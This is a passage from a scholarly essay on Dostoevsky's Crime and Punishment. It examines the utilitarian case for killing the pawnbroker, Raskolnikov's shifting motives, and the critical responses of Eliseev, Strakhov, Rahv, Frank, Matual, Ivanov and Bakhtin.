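The plan to kill a stranger for money has an older source than the Russian radicals. In Honoré de Balzac's *Père Goriot* (1835), the poor law student Rastignac asks his friend Bianchon, a medical student, whether he would kill an old mandarin in China if he could do it by willing it, without leaving Paris, and become rich. Rastignac wrongly attributes the question to Rousseau; a version had appeared in Chateaubriand's *The Genius of Christianity* (1802). Bianchon jokes that he is already on his thirty-third mandarin. Pressed for a serious reply, he asks whether the man is very old, then decides that it makes no difference and refuses.

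Farrell lists Balzac among the social critics who mattered most to Dostoevsky as novelists, and Dostoevsky's first published book was a translation of Balzac's *Eugénie Grandet*. Rastignac's conversation in Balzac's *Père Goriot* closely resembles the tavern scene. Two young men discuss a killing as a hypothetical question, one wonders whether the victim's age matters, and the man who answers would not do it. Rastignac also has sisters to provide for, as Raskolnikov has Dunya.

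Balzac's question has a different purpose, which is to test whether a person's conscience still works when nobody can catch him. The mandarin's death benefits only the killer and his family. The student in the tavern adds the hundred young people who would benefit, and he makes the victim a nuisance, while Balzac's mandarin has harmed no one. Dostoevsky also removes the distance between killer and victim, since Raskolnikov cannot kill Alyona Ivanovna with a nod and has to use an axe.

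### Did any radical defend such a murder?

Chernyshevsky knew English utilitarianism well, having translated and annotated Mill's *Principles of Political Economy*, but he departed from it in two ways. He denied that anyone ever makes the sacrifices Mill admired. He also relied more on knowledge and on people having enough to eat than Bentham, who did not trust private interest to serve the public unaided and designed laws and punishments to make crime leave the criminal worse off.

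Chernyshevsky's ranking of interests is also cruder than Bentham's sum. Bentham would oppose a measure that helps nine people slightly but harms a tenth person more than it helps the nine combined. Read literally, Chernyshevsky's rule that a large class's interests outrank a small one's would favour it. The student's hundred-for-one exchange makes the same mistake of counting heads, which puts him closer to Chernyshevsky than to Bentham, although all three agree that one may add up gains and losses across different people.

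None of this permits murder. Chernyshevsky even gives a reason to distrust the student's plan when he argues that money is as likely to harm people as to help them, and that a person's character is the only dependable source of good. Sitnikova sees a danger in a line of Chernyshevsky's novel that says anyone working at anything with a sensible aim is simply a person doing their work. But the line adds that it doesn't matter whether this person wears men's or women's clothes. It is about work being open to both sexes, and is hard to read as permission for crime.

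Montero Bosch (2016), in *1864. El asalto a la razón de Dostoievski*, defends Chernyshevsky as a democratic socialist who believed that coercion could not produce good and who disowned calls for indiscriminate violence. Montero Bosch also says that Dostoevsky never analysed Chernyshevsky's concepts. *The anthropological ethics of Chernyshevsky* argues that "reasonable egoism" is really altruism, because it aims for a society that turns innate selfishness into concern for others. But Chernyshevsky was less peaceful than Montero Bosch suggests. Katz and Wagner report that he came to think only a social revolution could change Russia, though he avoided revolutionary activity himself.

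*Young Russia*, a May 1862 proclamation by the Moscow student Pyotr Zaichnevsky, went further and called for killing the tsar's supporters without mercy if they resisted the revolution. It openly defended political killing for the common good, but that meant killing enemies in a civil war, not killing an old woman for her savings.

The nearest parallel came from a Moscow circle led by Nikolai Ishutin, whose members revered Chernyshevsky. In April 1866, while the novel was still appearing, one of them, Dmitry Karakozov, shot at the tsar and missed. Investigators then learned that another member, Viktor Fedoseev, had talked of poisoning his father to give the inheritance to the cause, which is almost the argument made in the tavern scene. Dostoevsky cannot have known of this when he wrote the scene, which was in print by the end of January. So far as anyone has shown, he did not copy the argument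 from any leading radical's published work, but he correctly guessed that some of the radicals' admirers might reason this way.

### The charge of slander

The first instalment angered Grigory Eliseev, who reviewed it in *The Contemporary* early in 1866. He asked whether any student had ever murdered someone in order to rob them, and what such a case could prove about students in general. He accused Dostoevsky of charging a whole body of young people with murder.

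By then a student had been arrested for such a murder. In January 1866, just before the first instalment came out, someone killed a Moscow moneylender named Popov and his servant, and the police later charged a student, Alexei Danilov. Dostoevsky's admirers took this as proof of his insight. The case answers Eliseev's first question but not his second. Danilov denied the crime, so he left no theory to compare with that of the student in the novel.

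Eliseev was wrong to say that the novel accuses students as a group of murder. Razumihin is as poor as Raskolnikov and has also had to leave the university, but he lives by translating and giving lessons. The complaint has more force against the tavern scene, where the narrator presents the argument for killing the old woman as ordinary youthful talk that Raskolnikov has often heard. This implies that such arguments were common among Russian students in the 1860s, but Dostoevsky offered Katkov only thin evidence for that, including a story he had heard in Moscow about an expelled student who planned to rob the mail and kill the postman.

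Nikolai Strakhov, a critic who had written for Dostoevsky's own journals, defended the book in *Notes of the Fatherland* in 1867. He argued that earlier novels had made nihilists ridiculous or vile, and that Dostoevsky was the first to show an unhappy one, a generous man torn apart by his theory. Strakhov thought Dostoevsky was grieving for the young, while Eliseev had thought he was accusing them. Strakhov was a friend of Dostoevsky's and hostile to the radicals, but he was right about Raskolnikov, who gives his last coins to the Marmeladovs and is far more sympathetic than a slanderer would have made him. That doesn't settle whether Dostoevsky described the radicals' beliefs fairly, because he could pity them and still attribute to them an opinion that most of them never held.

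## Did Raskolnikov kill because of the sum?

Strakhov saw Raskolnikov as a generous man torn apart by his theory, but Raskolnikov himself is much less sure that a theory made him kill. When he confesses to Sonya in Part V, chapter 4, he gives half a dozen explanations for the murder within a few minutes and withdraws most of them.

### What he tells Sonya

Raskolnikov first tells Sonya, wearily, that he killed "to plunder". She supposes that he was hungry or wanted to help his mother. He says he was not so hungry, and that he did want to help his mother, but "that's not the real thing either". He tells her that if he had killed simply from hunger, he would be happy now.

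Next Raskolnikov says that he wanted to become a Napoleon. He had asked himself what Napoleon would have done if he had needed to start his career with the robbery and murder of "some ridiculous old hag, a pawnbroker", instead of with Toulon and Egypt. He concluded that Napoleon would have strangled her without seeing anything to think about, and he followed his example. Sonya begs him to speak "without examples", and he takes the explanation back, calling it "almost all talk".

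He then says that if he had struggled on at the university, he might have become a teacher or clerk in ten or twelve years, earning a thousand roubles a year. By then grief would have worn out his mother, and his sister might have fared worse. The pawnbroker's money would have paid for his studies and his first years afterwards. The narrator says he repeats part of this "as though it were a lesson". When Sonya cries out that this can't be the reason, he says he only killed a louse, then concedes that he knows the pawnbroker wasn't one.

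His next account contradicts the story about his career. His mother would have sent the fees, and he could have earned the rest by giving lessons, as Razumihin does. He refused to work out of sulkiness and lay thinking in his dark garret. There he decided that people will never change, that power belongs to whoever dares to pick it up, and that nobody had yet dared to go straight for it. He says he killed the old woman because he wanted to have the daring.

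Finally, Raskolnikov says he wanted to find out "whether I was a louse like everybody else or a man". He denies that he killed to help his mother, to gain wealth and power, or to become a benefactor of mankind. He says he killed "for myself alone", and that at that moment he did not care whether he would go on to help people or live off them like a spider.

Raskolnikov never mentions the hundred young people from the tavern in this confession. The closest he comes is when he denies that he killed to become a benefactor of mankind.

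### What he says and does elsewhere

Raskolnikov is feverish when he talks to Sonya, and he changes his story again shortly before he gives himself up. He tells Dunya that he "wanted to do good to men" and would have made up for one piece of stupidity with "hundreds, thousands of good deeds" (Part VI, chapter 7). This repeats the student's reasoning, including the idea that good deeds can make up for a crime.

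At his trial in the epilogue, Raskolnikov blames his poverty and says he needed money for his first steps in life and expected to find three thousand roubles. But he also tells the court that he confessed out of heartfelt repentance, and the narrator later says that he did not repent, so his testimony about his motives may be just as unreliable.

His behaviour is better evidence. The purse held 317 roubles and 60 copecks, about a tenth of what he had hoped for, but he never opened it. Fear of the police explains why he hid the purse, but not why he never looked inside. By burying it, he gave up the gain that was supposed to justify the killing. Someone who had killed because of the sum would have had every reason to dig it up again.

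Raskolnikov's choice of victim suggests that the sum played a part. If he had wanted only to know whether he could step over a barrier, anybody would have served, and killing a harmless, well-loved person would have been a harder test. Yet he chose a usurer whom he had heard a student describe as worse than useless. He seems to have needed the student's argument to make the killing look permissible, even though he wanted to do it for other reasons.

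### The article "On Crime"

Raskolnikov's wish to be a Napoleon goes back to "On Crime", an article he wrote when he left the university, months before he heard the student in the tavern. Most of the article is about the criminal's state of mind, and it argues that illness always accompanies a crime. In Part III, chapter 5, Porfiry is more interested in a hint at the end, which Raskolnikov spells out as his extraordinary man theory. He claims that a few people may step over moral law, even by killing, if their idea requires it.

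Raskolnikov thinks a law of nature divides people into ordinary ones, who obey and reproduce, and extraordinary ones, who can "utter a new word". He says perhaps one person in a thousand has even a spark of independence, and one in millions has genius. He believes extraordinary people have an "inner right", but no official right, to commit crimes. It lets their conscience step over an obstacle only when they cannot put their idea into practice otherwise.

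Raskolnikov's main examples are Kepler and Newton. He argues that if Newton could have made his discoveries known only by sacrificing "one, a dozen, a hundred, or more men", Newton would have had the right, and even the duty, to eliminate them. He would not have had the right to murder people at random or to steal in the market. Raskolnikov adds that lawgivers such as Lycurgus, Solon, Mahomet and Napoleon were all criminals, because each broke an old law to make a new one and was willing to shed blood.

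Some of these examples are poor. Rosenshield points out in *Crime and Punishment, Napoleon and the Great Man Theory* that in Plutarch's account Lycurgus changed Spartan law gradually and with the people's consent. It is also hard to imagine Newton having to kill anyone to make gravity known. Rosenshield adds that Raskolnikov makes a "new word" the mark of greatness, which allows a penniless student with no army to qualify.

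Raskolnikov's theory agrees with utilitarianism on the Newton example if the discoveries do more good than the deaths do harm. The two disagree about who may kill and what the killing must achieve. This comparison assumes that the killer in each case has no better way to reach the goal.

| Who kills, and for what | Utilitarianism | Extraordinary man theory |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, to publish discoveries that do far more good than the deaths do harm | Right | Right |
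| Newton's printer, an ordinary man, for the same purpose | Right | Forbidden |
| A conqueror, for a great idea that leaves people worse off | Wrong | Permitted |

The tavern argument would permit anyone to kill the old woman if they could get her money and spend it well. Raskolnikov's theory gives the right to kill to only a few people, so he needs a way to identify them. Porfiry asks whether they could wear a special uniform or have themselves branded. Raskolnikov replies that ordinary people who mistake themselves for extraordinary ones never go very far, and usually punish themselves. A utilitarian doesn't need to answer Porfiry's question, because the killer's identity matters only so far as it affects the results.

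Paul Spiteri, in *The Philosophical Problem in Dostoevsky's Crime and Punishment*, nevertheless calls the theory utilitarianism in its most extreme form. He thinks that pursuing the greatest good leads naturally, and perhaps inevitably, to the great man who kills for it. He relies on the condition that the crime must serve an idea, which in the David Magarshack translation he uses is one "on which the welfare of all mankind may depend". In Garnett's weaker wording, the idea is only "sometimes, perhaps, of benefit to the whole of humanity". If it benefits humanity only sometimes, the theory also covers the conqueror in the table, which no utilitarian can accept. Bentham also could not have accepted the description of most people as "mere material".

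Spiteri is more convincing about the confession, where he thinks Raskolnikov drops the goal and keeps only the power. Raskolnikov's idea of the great man has also changed by then. In Part III, he expects great men to consult their conscience and to feel "great sadness on earth", but the Napoleon he describes to Sonya feels no pang and sees nothing to question. Rosenshield argues that Raskolnikov's other ideas about Napoleon contradict the article and are the real basis of the murder.

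If Rosenshield is right, the sum is incompatible with Raskolnikov's motive. Raskolnikov tells Sonya that merely asking whether a human being is a louse "proved that it wasn't so for me". By this standard, anyone who has to calculate before killing has already failed, and that would include the student.

### Hegel's heroes

Philip Rahv (1960), in *Dostoevsky in Crime and Punishment*, traces the theory to the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Hegel thought that a few "world-historical individuals", such as Caesar, Alexander and Napoleon, move history towards a goal. As O'Kidhain (2011) summarises Hegel's idea in *Dostoevsky's Hegelian Parody in Crime and Punishment*, these heroes follow their own passions, largely unaware of what they are bringing about, while everyone else looks after the community and upholds inherited rules. Hegel excuses the heroes' crimes because the heroes move history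 towards its goal.

Hegel thinks history advances "Spirit", and he does not measure that progress in happiness. His heroes are usually unhappy. So an argument taken from Hegel can justify killing for the sake of a result without being utilitarian.

Rahv considers Raskolnikov's version a caricature because it turns Hegel's idea into a theory of human nature. For Hegel, a great man is someone through whom history has moved, so other people can recognise him only afterwards. But if great men are a separate kind of person from birth, a young man can hope to find out whether he is one by trying something terrible. Raskolnikov gets closer to Hegel in prison, where he reasons that the men who seized power "succeeded and so they were right", while he failed and so had no right to try.

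Rahv's evidence that Dostoevsky took this from Hegel is a letter of February 1854, in which Dostoevsky asked his brother to send him Hegel, particularly the *Philosophy of History*, and said his whole future depended on it. O'Kidhain quotes the same request from Joseph Frank's biography, but there the title is *History of Philosophy*, which is a different work. The passage on heroes comes from the *Philosophy of History*. O'Kidhain adds that no record shows whether the book reached him. Dostoevsky could have heard about Hegel's heroes in the radical circles he joined in the 1840s, but the letter is weak evidence that he took the idea from Hegel.

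### Poverty, pride or fate

Pisarev, who had praised Bazarov for having no principles, reviewed the novel in 1867. According to David Matual's *Fate in Crime and Punishment*, Pisarev took the references to Raskolnikov's poverty at face value and held that he kills only for money. This reading would clear the radicals' ideas of blame, and it fits Chernyshevsky's belief that most cruelty comes from want. Raskolnikov's testimony at the trial also supports Pisarev's reading.

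Matual objects that a man who killed for money would have counted it, though he accepts poverty as the background to the crime. That seems right. Raskolnikov would probably never have thought of robbing a pawnbroker if he had been comfortable, but Razumihin was also poor and did not become a murderer.

Joseph Frank gives the sum a much larger part. In his reading, Dostoevsky uses Raskolnikov's psychology to expose a contradiction in the radicals' ideology, in which humanitarian calculation has egoism as a hidden consequence. Raskolnikov believes he is killing for humanity, but realizes while talking to Sonya that he killed for himself. There is a good case for this reading, since someone who decides that a stranger must die for the good of all has already set himself above her as a judge. Even the student in the tavern goes from talking about helping the poor to talking about the need for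 great men.

But the dates count against a simple version of this reading. Raskolnikov had divided mankind into material and masters months before he heard the student's arithmetic, so his pride can't have grown out of that speech. He seems to have been attracted to greatness already and to have found the sum convenient. Frank could answer that both ideas were current among the same young radicals, and that it doesn't matter which one Raskolnikov came to first.

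Rahv thinks the novel never really settles Raskolnikov's motive. Dostoevsky worried about this, and wrote himself a note to remove the uncertainty and "explain the murder this way or that way". Rahv prefers the contradictions of the finished book, and regards them as a victory of the artist in Dostoevsky over the polemicist. He considers Raskolnikov something new in fiction, a criminal in search of his own motive.

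Yet in the same essay, Rahv writes that Raskolnikov killed "for himself alone", under the influence of unconscious urges and "over-conscious theories". Rahv's evidence includes the repulsion Raskolnikov felt for the pawnbroker weeks before he worked out a plan. This is a good reason to think that his dislike of her came before his argument for killing her. But his dislike doesn't explain why he killed her, since many of her other customers must have disliked her as much.

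Matual lists six motives that the novel supports: poverty, the humanitarian argument, the great man theory, a wish to prove himself free, a desire to suffer, and an unbalanced mind. He adds a seventh, fate. In Part I Raskolnikov wakes from a nightmare, feels free of his obsession, and for no clear reason takes a longer way home through the Haymarket. There he happens to learn that the pawnbroker will be alone the next evening. He finds an axe under a bench, and a hay cart hides him as he goes through the gate of her building. After the murders he shelters in a flat that painters have just left.

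Other scholars, including Robert Louis Jackson, think Raskolnikov talks about fate because he won't admit that the crime follows from his own thinking. Matual grants that this could explain the coincidences, but he finds stronger evidence in Part VI, where Porfiry suggests that God may have been waiting for this. He concludes that God may have willed the murder so that Raskolnikov could suffer and be saved.

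Matual defends this by saying that the consequences of the evil act are what matter. But then God would be reasoning much as the student does, and with a worse ratio, since two women die for the sake of one man's soul. A believer can answer that only God may decide who lives and who dies, which is close to what Sonya says in the confession scene. Still, anyone who adopts Matual's reading can hardly also use the novel to show that good results never justify a killing.

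### If he did not do it for others

The evidence best supports the view that Raskolnikov killed to prove something about himself, and that the student's argument helped him think he was allowed to. If so, *Crime and Punishment* is not the story of a utilitarian who acts on his theory and discovers that it is false. Raskolnikov's collapse can't refute a plan to help a hundred people, since he never tried to use the money to help them.

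But a utilitarian can't dismiss the case by saying that Raskolnikov was no utilitarian. Mill held that a person's motive affects how we should judge the person but not whether the act was right. In his example, someone who saves a drowning man in the hope of being paid still does the right thing. By the same reasoning, if killing the pawnbroker and spending her money on others had produced the most good overall, it would have been right even for a vain young man who wanted to feel like Napoleon. His selfishness doesn't make any of the student's premises false, so a utilitarian who thinks the murder was wrong still has to say which one is false.

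Motive matters indirectly because it affects what the killer is likely to do next. The student assumed that whoever killed the old woman would spend her money on the poor. A man who kills her to test his own nerve is unlikely to do that, and Raskolnikov did not.

By itself, Raskolnikov's misuse of the utilitarian argument tells us little about utilitarianism in particular, though a critic may say the novel shows how easily the theory can serve as an excuse. People have also excused killing in the name of God, their country and justice. Raskolnikov himself spent a month "troubling benevolent Providence" to witness that he had a noble object (Part III, chapter 6).

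The criticism is stronger if it concerns the figures, because they are estimated by the person who wants to kill the victim. Raskolnikov expected to find about nine times as much as he did, and he never names a family outside his own circle that the money would rescue. A flat prohibition on killing would have given him nothing to estimate. This is a reason not to trust people in his position with the calculation, but it doesn't show that a correct calculation would give the wrong answer.

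Frank's claim would be a stronger objection to utilitarianism if weighing lives against each other always turned people into egoists, because utilitarians could not then follow their theory without ceasing to care about the people it is meant to help. The novel does not show that this always happens. Raskolnikov was proud before he heard the sum, and the student who recites it with passion goes back to playing billiards.

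## What does the novel set against the arithmetic?

Dostoevsky answers the student's tavern argument in *Crime and Punishment* with scenes. No character goes through its premises and points out a false one. The officer proposes another game of billiards, Porfiry is more interested in Raskolnikov's article, and Sonya is too horrified to argue. The scenes bear on different parts of the argument, so a scene can succeed completely and still leave most of it unanswered.

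### "A certain percentage"

The day before the murder, soon after reading his mother's letter, Raskolnikov sees a drunk girl of fifteen or sixteen staggering along a boulevard (Part I, chapter 4). Her dress is torn, and a well-dressed man is following her. Raskolnikov rushes at the man with his fists, and a policeman steps between them. Raskolnikov gives the policeman twenty copecks to take the girl home in a cab. Then his mood changes, and he shouts at the policeman to let the man amuse himself. He sits on the bench she has left and works out what will become of her: a beating from her mother, the streets, the hospital, drink, and "her life over at eighteen or nineteen".

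Raskolnikov reflects that "a certain percentage, they tell us, must every year go" that way so that the rest may remain chaste. He says bitterly that such scientific words are a great comfort, and that once someone says "percentage" there is nothing more to worry about. Then he asks himself, "what if Dounia were one of the percentage!"

This way of talking goes back to the moral statistics of Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874), a Belgian astronomer who applied the mathematics of astronomy to society. In an 1835 book, he studied the French criminal courts from 1826 to 1831 and found that the same crimes recurred every year with the same frequency. He writes, in a passage reprinted in MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime* (2006), that we can predict how many people will become murderers, forgers and poisoners, almost as we can predict births and deaths. He thought that society creates the conditions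 for these crimes and that the criminal is its instrument.

But Quetelet found the regularity comforting. The figures would stay the same only as long as their causes did, so better institutions and education could improve people. Nor does he suggest, in the passage that MacTutor reprints, that some people's ruin protects everybody else. Suppose that 20 girls in every thousand are ruined each year. If the policeman gets this one home safely, the number falls to 19, and no other girl has to take her place. Raskolnikov turns the rate into a trade when he says "so that the rest may remain chaste", as if a few girls had to be ruined to keep the others safe. The student's argument has the same form.

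If the passage succeeds, it shows that people accept someone's ruin more easily when they think of her as a number, but not that the number is wrong or that adding people up is a mistake. Raskolnikov protests only when his sister might be included, whereas Bentham's equal counting requires him to mind just as much about a stranger. A utilitarian could also point out that the girl on the boulevard, whom Raskolnikov gave up on within minutes, is exactly the sort of person the student wants to save from vice and the Lock hospitals.

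Still, his point about percentages also applies to the student's sum, because "one death" is much easier to accept than a particular old woman with a broken skull.

### The mare

Later that day Raskolnikov falls asleep in some bushes and dreams that he is seven years old, walking with his father past a tavern (Part I, chapter 5). A drunken peasant called Mikolka has harnessed a small old mare to a huge cart and invited a crowd to climb in. When she can't pull it, he beats her with a whip, then with a shaft, and finally with an iron crowbar until she dies. The boy kisses her bleeding head and attacks Mikolka with his fists. His father carries him off, saying "it's not our business".

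The mare resembles the pawnbroker. She is old, and Mikolka complains that she is "just eating her head off", so in his eyes she costs more than she is worth. Someone in the crowd even calls for an axe. The father's excuse is close to the student's remark that the old woman's death has nothing to do with him. When Raskolnikov wakes, he puts himself in Mikolka's place, imagining that he strikes the old woman on the head and treads in her blood. He doubts that he has the nerve to do it, though he does not doubt his reasoning.

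The dream can't serve as a counterexample to utilitarianism. The beating amuses a few drunkards but gives the mare an agonising death, and Bentham explicitly wanted animals' suffering to count. Mikolka defends himself by saying that the mare is his property, not that he is doing any good. At most, the dream could show that Raskolnikov recognises through his horror something about the student's plan that he missed in his reasoning.

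The boy feels horror because he pities the mare, and her suffering is real. Horror is often a bad guide, since many people feel it at the sight of surgery, but the boy isn't squeamish and runs towards the blood. His pity is a limited guide too, because pity goes to the victim one can see. The hundred young people are not in the dream, and a utilitarian will say that they suffer no less for being out of sight.

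I think the scene does establish the more modest point that someone who can accept a conclusion only while he avoids picturing it has good reason to recheck his premises. Raskolnikov prays and renounces his "accursed" dream, but he doesn't recheck his premises.

### Lizaveta

Raskolnikov chooses an hour when Lizaveta is supposed to be out, but she comes home and finds Alyona Ivanovna's body while he is going through the old woman's trunk (Part I, chapter 7). He kills Lizaveta with the sharp edge of the axe, having used the blunt side on Alyona Ivanovna. Years of ill-treatment have so crushed Lizaveta that she doesn't guard her face and only holds out her left hand, as if to motion him away.

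None of the premises of the tavern argument apply to Lizaveta. She harms nobody and has no fortune, and the student had used her suffering as a reason for killing her sister, the pawnbroker. Raskolnikov has no theory about Lizaveta either. In Part III, chapter 6, he wonders why he scarcely ever thinks of her, "as though I hadn't killed her", and all the explanations he later gives Sonya are about the pawnbroker.

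A killing can go as planned, though a reader might conclude from the novel that it never does. The risk of a second death therefore doesn't rule out the student's exchange of one death for a hundred lives, and a utilitarian can count that risk against the killing in the calculation.

Lizaveta's death raises a more awkward problem for the student. Raskolnikov kills her in panic, but she was a witness, and the student's plan required the killer to escape because the money could not reach the hundred if the police recovered it. So anyone who accepted the first murder for the sake of the hundred has a reason to accept the second, unlike someone who accepted it because the old woman was a spiteful usurer. Hardly any reader would defend killing Lizaveta, however many people it might help. A utilitarian now has to defend the arithmetic without relying on the victim's unpleasantness, though readers'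 reluctance doesn't prove that the arithmetic is wrong.

### Sonya's two replies

When Raskolnikov tells Sonya that he has only killed a louse, she answers, "A human being—a louse!" (Part V, chapter 4). She gives no argument, but he takes the word back at once. If she is right, the old woman counts as much as anybody else. Bentham would have agreed, and by the student's figures a hundred lives would still outweigh hers. To rule out that trade, Sonya would have to mean that nobody may weigh a human life against benefits to other people, which her words allow but don't state.

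Sonya goes further in reply to a question Raskolnikov asked earlier in the same chapter. Luzhin has just tried to frame her for theft. Raskolnikov asks her to suppose she had known for certain that Luzhin's intentions would ruin her stepmother Katerina Ivanovna and the children. He asks which of the two she would let die if the choice were hers: Katerina Ivanovna, or Luzhin, who would otherwise survive to do more harm.

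This is a better test than the tavern argument. Raskolnikov has removed all doubt about the facts. He has replaced the nameless hundred with a family for whom Sonya has already given up everything, and chosen a man most readers despise by this point. He also asks only which of them should die, without asking Sonya to do the killing.

Sonya objects that this could not happen and that she can't know Divine Providence. Then she asks, "who has made me a judge to decide who is to live".

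Sonya's refusal to consider an imaginary case is a weak defence, because such cases help people find out what they believe. Her appeal to Providence doesn't challenge the arithmetic, since it suggests that somebody who knew enough could decide. Her question about the judge is much stronger, and one doesn't have to believe in God to ask it. It distinguishes knowing which outcome is better from having the right to bring it about. A doctor may know that an operation would help a patient and still have no right to operate if the patient refuses. If Sonya is right, the student could be correct about every benefit and loss, and it still wouldn't follow that anyone may kill the pawnbroker.

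Raskolnikov complains that Sonya hasn't dared to decide even whether Luzhin should go on doing wicked things. He has a point. If the outcome depends on her, saying nothing is also a choice, and somebody will die because of it. A doctor with two dying patients and one dose of medicine has to choose between them, no matter who made him a judge. Sonya could answer that the doctor is choosing whom to help, while Raskolnikov is leading up to a killing. Utilitarians and deontologists disagree about whether that difference matters when the results are the same, and the scene doesn't settle it. The case is also less remote than Sonya thinks, since in the next chapter Katerina Ivanovna, whose landlady has turned her out after the quarrel with Luzhin, dies of consumption.

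### Giving up oneself and giving up someone else

Sonya won't decide who is to live, but she has sacrificed herself to feed her family. Dunya is ready to do something similar by marrying Luzhin for her brother's sake. Raskolnikov objects to both sacrifices. In Part I, chapter 4, he reflects that Dunya would never sell herself for her own comfort, but will do it for someone she loves. He thinks people in this position "learn to be Jesuitical" and persuade themselves that a thing is their duty because its object is good. In Part IV, chapter 4, he tells Sonya that her worst sin is to have destroyed herself "for nothing", since she isn't saving anybody. He adds that she too has destroyed a life, "your own (it's all the same!)".

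If two sacrifices involve the same losses and gains, the arithmetic gives them the same total, whether or not the person who loses has agreed. Mill thought a sacrifice wasted if it didn't add to happiness, and Raskolnikov also applies this test to Sonya. A utilitarian can say that people usually know best what they can bear to lose, and that everyone would live in fear if others could make the choice for them. These are good reasons to be wary of sacrificing other people, but they make consent important only because of its effects.

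Dunya expresses the opposite view without knowing that her brother has committed murder. In Part III, chapter 3, when he accuses her of selling herself, she replies, "If I ruin anyone, it is only myself", and adds, "I am not committing a murder". He turns so pale that she is frightened. She distinguishes between what is hers to give away and what isn't. If her distinction is sound, the student needed the old woman's consent, and no number of beneficiaries could replace it.

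In practice, it is harder to tell whether people sacrifice themselves or are sacrificed by others. Sonya turned to prostitution only after Katerina Ivanovna had jeered at her for sparing herself, and Marmeladov drinks some of what she earns. Raskolnikov suspects that his mother has a "secret conscience-prick" about sacrificing her daughter to her son. He is right to be uneasy, because people who live on someone else's self-sacrifice may have helped to bring it about. It is strange, then, that he refuses the sacrifice Dunya freely offers him but kills and robs Alyona Ivanovna.

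### The epilogue

In the Siberian prison, Raskolnikov would be glad to blame himself, but his conscience finds only "a simple blunder which might happen to anyone" (Epilogue, chapter 2). He asks how his theory was any stupider than others people have held since the world began. He means his theory of extraordinary men, which includes benefactors of mankind who seized power. He never mentions the hundred young people in the student's sum, so he doesn't repeat that argument or take it back. The narrator suggests that he may already have been dimly aware of a "fundamental falsity in himself and his convictions", but doesn't explain what it was.

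Raskolnikov then falls ill and dreams that a plague from Asia is destroying the world. Its victims go mad, yet they have never been so sure of their scientific conclusions and moral convictions. Each thinks he alone has the truth. They can't agree on what is good or evil, or on whom to condemn, so they abandon their trades and fields and kill one another.

The dream is an argument against letting each person act on his own certainty. Raskolnikov could reply that he gave the right to kill only to a very few, but he never had a reliable way to tell who they were, and everyone in the dream is as confident as he was. The dream is a weaker objection to the student's sum, because nobody in it is adding up benefits to other people, and Bentham wanted a public standard partly because he distrusted private moral conviction. It counts against the sum only when the person who wants to act on it also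 supplies the figures, as Raskolnikov did. The dream even keeps part of his theory, since a few "pure" people are to survive and found a new race, although nobody has seen them or heard their voices.

Raskolnikov changes only after Sonya has been ill and he has missed her. They meet on a river bank, and something seems to fling him at her feet. That evening he can't think about anything for long. The narrator says, "Life had stepped into the place of theory." In the first rush of feeling, his crime seems to him "an external, strange fact with which he had no concern". Under his pillow is a New Testament that Lizaveta, one of the two women he killed, once brought to Sonya, but the narrator doesn't report him thinking about either victim.

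The epilogue therefore does not refute the tavern argument. Raskolnikov hasn't found a false premise in it, and some readers, including the philosopher Lev Shestov, have not found his conversion convincing. The epilogue works better as an answer to Raskolnikov himself. If the argument was not his real reason for killing, refuting it would not have cured him. Someone who recovers from a delusion that strangers are following him usually stops finding his inferences persuasive without locating the error in each one. But people can also lose interest in sound arguments, so we still need a reason to think that this one was mistaken.

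### Ivanov: "thou art"

The Symbolist poet Vyacheslav Ivanov (1866–1949) thought Raskolnikov's mistake was in how he regarded other people. In *Dostoevsky and the Novel-Tragedy*, Ivanov (1911) starts from the idea that people naturally treat everything and everyone around them as objects to use. Utilitarian morality limits this at first, and altruism limits it further. But a person who wants to know the world still makes everything in it an object of his own mind, and may come to believe that he is the only source of right and wrong. Ivanov reads the dream of the plague as Raskolnikov's own condition spread to all humanity.

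Ivanov finds an alternative in Dostoevsky that he calls "penetration" (*proniknovenie*), an inner shift that lets someone perceive another self as a second subject. Its formula is "thou art", which Ivanov explains as experiencing the other person's being as one's own, beyond just knowing that the person exists. He doesn't think proof can bring this about, and he contrasts Dostoevsky with Tolstoy, who followed Socrates in looking for goodness in correct knowledge. If Ivanov is right, the epilogue isn't flawed because Raskolnikov changes without hearing an argument.

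The student in the tavern treats the pawnbroker as an object. He says she has no idea what she is living for, and there is no sign that he has ever asked her. But the hundred young people are subjects too. Someone who fully grasped that all hundred and one exist might be more distressed than the student and might still count lives. Experiencing other people's lives as one's own also carries a risk. People readily accept a loss in one part of their own life for a gain in another, and someone who felt everyone's life as their own might trade between people in the same way.

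Ivanov also describes the other self, in the translation by Bird (2001), in *Understanding Dostoevsky*, as "an original, boundless, and autonomous world". If we take "boundless" literally and give the old woman's life infinite value, the arithmetic changes. Suppose that each of the hundred gains a finite amount *g*, such as some years without hunger. Then

100 × *g* < ∞,

and killing her is wrong however many people it helps. But this has consequences that few people would accept. A hundred infinite values add up to no more than one, so there would be no reason to save a hundred people from a fire instead of a single person. Nobody could accept even a tiny risk to life for the sake of convenience, as everyone who allows cars on the roads does. Ivanov wasn't proposing a calculation, of course. His view rests on faith, and he thought that without God a person's love would never reach anyone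 else, like an arrow that flies in a circle and strikes the archer.

### Bakhtin: nobody can sum up a living person

Mikhail Bakhtin (1895–1975), a philosopher and literary theorist, published a book on Dostoevsky in 1929 and revised it in 1963. According to Bird, Bakhtin praised Ivanov for noticing "penetration" but complained that Ivanov had treated it as a theme without showing how it shapes the way the novels are written. Bakhtin says that a character's consciousness "does not become a simple object of the author's consciousness" (quoted in Tihanov, *The Dynamics of Dialogue*, 2001). He called the result polyphony, in which each voice "bears a part complete in itself" (quoted in Lunacharsky's 1929 review of the book).

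Polyphony would help explain why nobody in the novel refutes the student. Bakhtin remarks in his notes *Toward a Reworking of the Dostoevsky Book* that Dostoevsky chose as his main heroes only people he had not finished arguing with. Bakhtin thought the ending of *Crime and Punishment*, where the author does have the last word, was merely conventional.

Bakhtin also concluded that nobody can finally sum up a living person from outside, because that person can always say or do something that makes the verdict false. The student's estimate of the old woman is such a verdict, but Quetelet's figures are not, since they predict only how many people will commit murder, not which ones. Bakhtin admired Dostoevsky for not explaining his characters by their upbringing or surroundings. Tihanov considers that a failing, because it leaves out the social causes of crime. The girl on the boulevard supports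 Tihanov's complaint, as her future depends heavily on who finds her and on whether her mother throws her out.

Raskolnikov is the best evidence for Bakhtin's view. In prison he has murdered two people and is no use to anyone, and the other convicts shout that he ought to be killed. By the student's standard he is worse than the pawnbroker, who never killed anybody. Yet he begins to change, and anyone who had calculated his worth a few weeks earlier and acted on the result would have been wrong about him. By killing Alyona Ivanovna, he took away her chance to change.

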